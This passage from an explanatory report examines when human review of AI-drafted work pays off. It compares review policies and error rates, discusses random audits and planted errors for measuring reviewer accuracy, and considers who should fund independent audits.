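According to a footnote in the paper, experts examined all the incidents, and none "were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This probably means that a reviewer wouldn't have caught the faults, but the wording is unclear, and the experts made their judgment after the event.

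Even if automatic approval lets a few errors through, it can reduce the total number that get through if reviewers use the saved time well. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 20 errors, only two of which are in the safest half, and an error takes five minutes to find on average.

| Policy | Reviewers' time | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 1,000 changes for 5 minutes each | 5,000 min | 7.4 |
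| Skip the safest 500 and check the rest for 10 minutes each | 5,000 min | 4.4 |
| Skip the safest 500 and check the rest for 5 minutes each | 2,500 min | 8.6 |

The last policy saves the most time and misses the most errors. A manager who is judged on time saved would choose it.

### When a person adds nothing

Human checking sometimes makes the result worse, which is the strongest objection to preserving it. Jain and colleagues cite a review that found that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone, and that people find it harder to add anything when the AI is already more accurate.

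| Task | One person alone | AI alone | Person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking (Jain and colleagues) | 75.1% | 87.7% | 89.3% to 91.3% |
| Choosing job candidates (Dell'Acqua's recruiters) | 72.3% | 85% | 74.4% |
| Rating mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | Not measured | 70% | 62% to 71% |

The suggestions in the mammogram experiment didn't come from a real AI, and in the fact-checking study several people voted on each sentence they handled. But the main difference between the tasks is that the recruiters and radiologists had the final say on every case, while the fact-checkers decided only the sentences on which the AI was least confident. The fact-checkers were more accurate than the AI on those sentences, whereas the recruiters and radiologists overruled many correct suggestions.

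The fact-checkers also got better with practice. In a later round, those working alone were right 82.7% of the time, and combining their votes with the AI's confident answers gave 90.3% accuracy. In the first round, the AI had been almost 13 points more accurate than one person alone, and an employer who removed the fact-checkers for that reason would have lost their later contribution.

Review takes time and money even when it finds no errors. Lijo compared briefs written by a stronger AI model alone with briefs drafted by a weaker model and reviewed by the stronger one. The reviewer checked every line of 20 drafts and corrected nothing, because the drafts contained no errors. Drafting and review together took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger model write alone, and cost 2.2 times as much. A human reviewer would presumably have been slower and more expensive.

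Where errors are too rare to justify routine review, an employer should stop it. A law or contract may still require a named person to take responsibility, but a signature from someone who catches no errors gives the patient or client no extra protection.

### Auditing the drafts nobody reads

Once people stop reading some of the drafts, nobody will notice if a new version of the AI makes more mistakes in them. The employer therefore needs someone to check a random sample of all drafts, including those the AI rates as safe.

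*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, and illustrates the danger of checking only the cases an AI flags. Even if the AI flagged every error it could detect, reviewing only those cases would bring 21 jurisdictions within the target error rate. Reviewing some unflagged cases as well would raise that number to 27, because people can find kinds of error that the AI can't detect.

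A small audit can detect a high error rate, but it can't distinguish a low rate from an even lower one. If an auditor checks 100 finished drafts and finds nothing wrong, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all its drafts contain an error. If the auditor finds errors in three drafts, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to more than 8%. Auditing 100 drafts every month for a year gives a much more precise estimate, if the AI and the kind of work stay the same.

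A company can estimate how many errors get past its reviewers by auditing finished work at random, and what share they catch by planting errors in drafts. A company that does both can tell whether its finished work is good because the reviewers are careful or because the drafts were already good.

### What to report, and who pays

Lijo proposes reporting rules that would make it harder to present skipped checking as a saving. Under these rules, researchers would time real work with and without the tool, rather than ask people how much time they saved, and would state which kind of average they used. They would also report the results of blind audits. If the tool saved time but let more errors through, they would report the break-even cost of an error as well. Anyone claiming that drafts no longer need review would have to show enough clean audits of that kind of work to support the claim.

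In the earlier example of a tool that saves 18 minutes per task, a vendor following these rules would also have to advertise the extra errors and the ten-hour break-even point. A hospital and a marketing agency could reasonably make opposite decisions from the same figures.

Whether workers check AI output may also depend on what they see their colleagues do. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), simulated workers learned from one another. Checking collapsed when they could see others using AI output without checking it, but nearly everyone checked when they could clearly see others checking. Making checking easier didn't reduce the losses from over-reliance in this model, which conflicts with Lijo's prediction. Real teams may behave differently from either model, but publicly ranking employees by minutes saved seems a poor idea.

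To distinguish reliably between error rates of 2% and 5%, an auditor would need to check nearly 600 finished pieces of work made with the tool and as many made without it, which would take about 390 hours at 20 minutes each. A company that completes 2,000 tasks a month and saves 18 minutes on each would gain 600 hours a month. The audit would use about two thirds of one month's saving, and a small clinic could not spare the hours.

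The vendor could pay for the initial comparison, because it can spread the expense over all its customers. But a vendor that also chooses the auditor and defines what counts as an error has a strong incentive to find few errors. A sensible arrangement would be for the vendor to pay and for the buyers, or a body acting for them, to choose the auditor. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* similarly calls for independent or government assessors to examine what AI companies report about their own oversight. It warns against relying on voluntary access, because redactions hid most of the decisive evidence in the most extensive outside assessment so far.

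The buyer is better placed to pay for routine audits, since it holds the source material and suffers from the errors. The money shouldn't come from the budget of a manager who is judged on time saved, because that manager would gain by auditing less. Checking 100 pieces a month would take about 33 hours. The company should subtract those hours from the 600 it counts as saved and report a saving of about 567 hours.
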